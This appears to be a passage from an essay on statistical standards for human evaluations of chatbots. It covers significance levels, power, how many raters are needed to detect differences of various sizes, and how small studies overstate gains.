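A team that changes its chatbot every week can't recruit 144 people to test each change, and it doesn't have to, because the standard applies to public claims, not to every decision. Suppose the developer of A and B had no reason beforehand to expect either to be better, and considered large differences as plausible as small ones. A lead of 0.25 for B with a standard error of 0.22 would then mean about an 87 per cent chance that B is better. The chance is lower if most changes make little difference. But if switching to B is free and easy to reverse, the developer can reasonably switch and save the full study for a release it wants to advertise. Mei and colleagues accept a similar trade-off in reporting if researchers are open about it.

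Recruiting enough raters is harder when they have to be doctors or lawyers, and finding 144 of them may be impossible. If so, the developer can only make claims about the experts it asked.

The thresholds can also be criticised as arbitrary. The 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power are conventions, and a p-value of 0.049 is hardly better evidence than one of 0.051. The standard would work with other values if the developer fixed them in advance, and readers can use the interval to apply their own. The standard doesn't set a number of raters, because that depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. With the invented study's variances and ten ratings per person, a developer needs about 20 raters to detect a difference of half a point, 72 for a quarter of a point and 440 for a tenth. A developer could choose half a point just to save money, but would have to give reasons,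 which readers could dispute.

A study should report all of this even when the gain looks large. Three raters and 100 items can be enough to detect a very large difference, but a gain can also look large in a small study by chance. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65 per cent of people prefer one of two systems. A study that asks 25 people has only about a 30 per cent chance of a significant result. To get one, at least 18 of the 25 (72 per cent) must choose the better system, so the result would overstate how many people prefer it. The size of a gain can also depend on the method, as in Smith and colleagues' length contest.

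Large gains take little rater time to demonstrate properly. The 20 raters who could detect a half-point improvement would need about 13 hours in total, including instructions, which is less than the invented study's three raters needed. A repeat would bring the total to about 25 hours.
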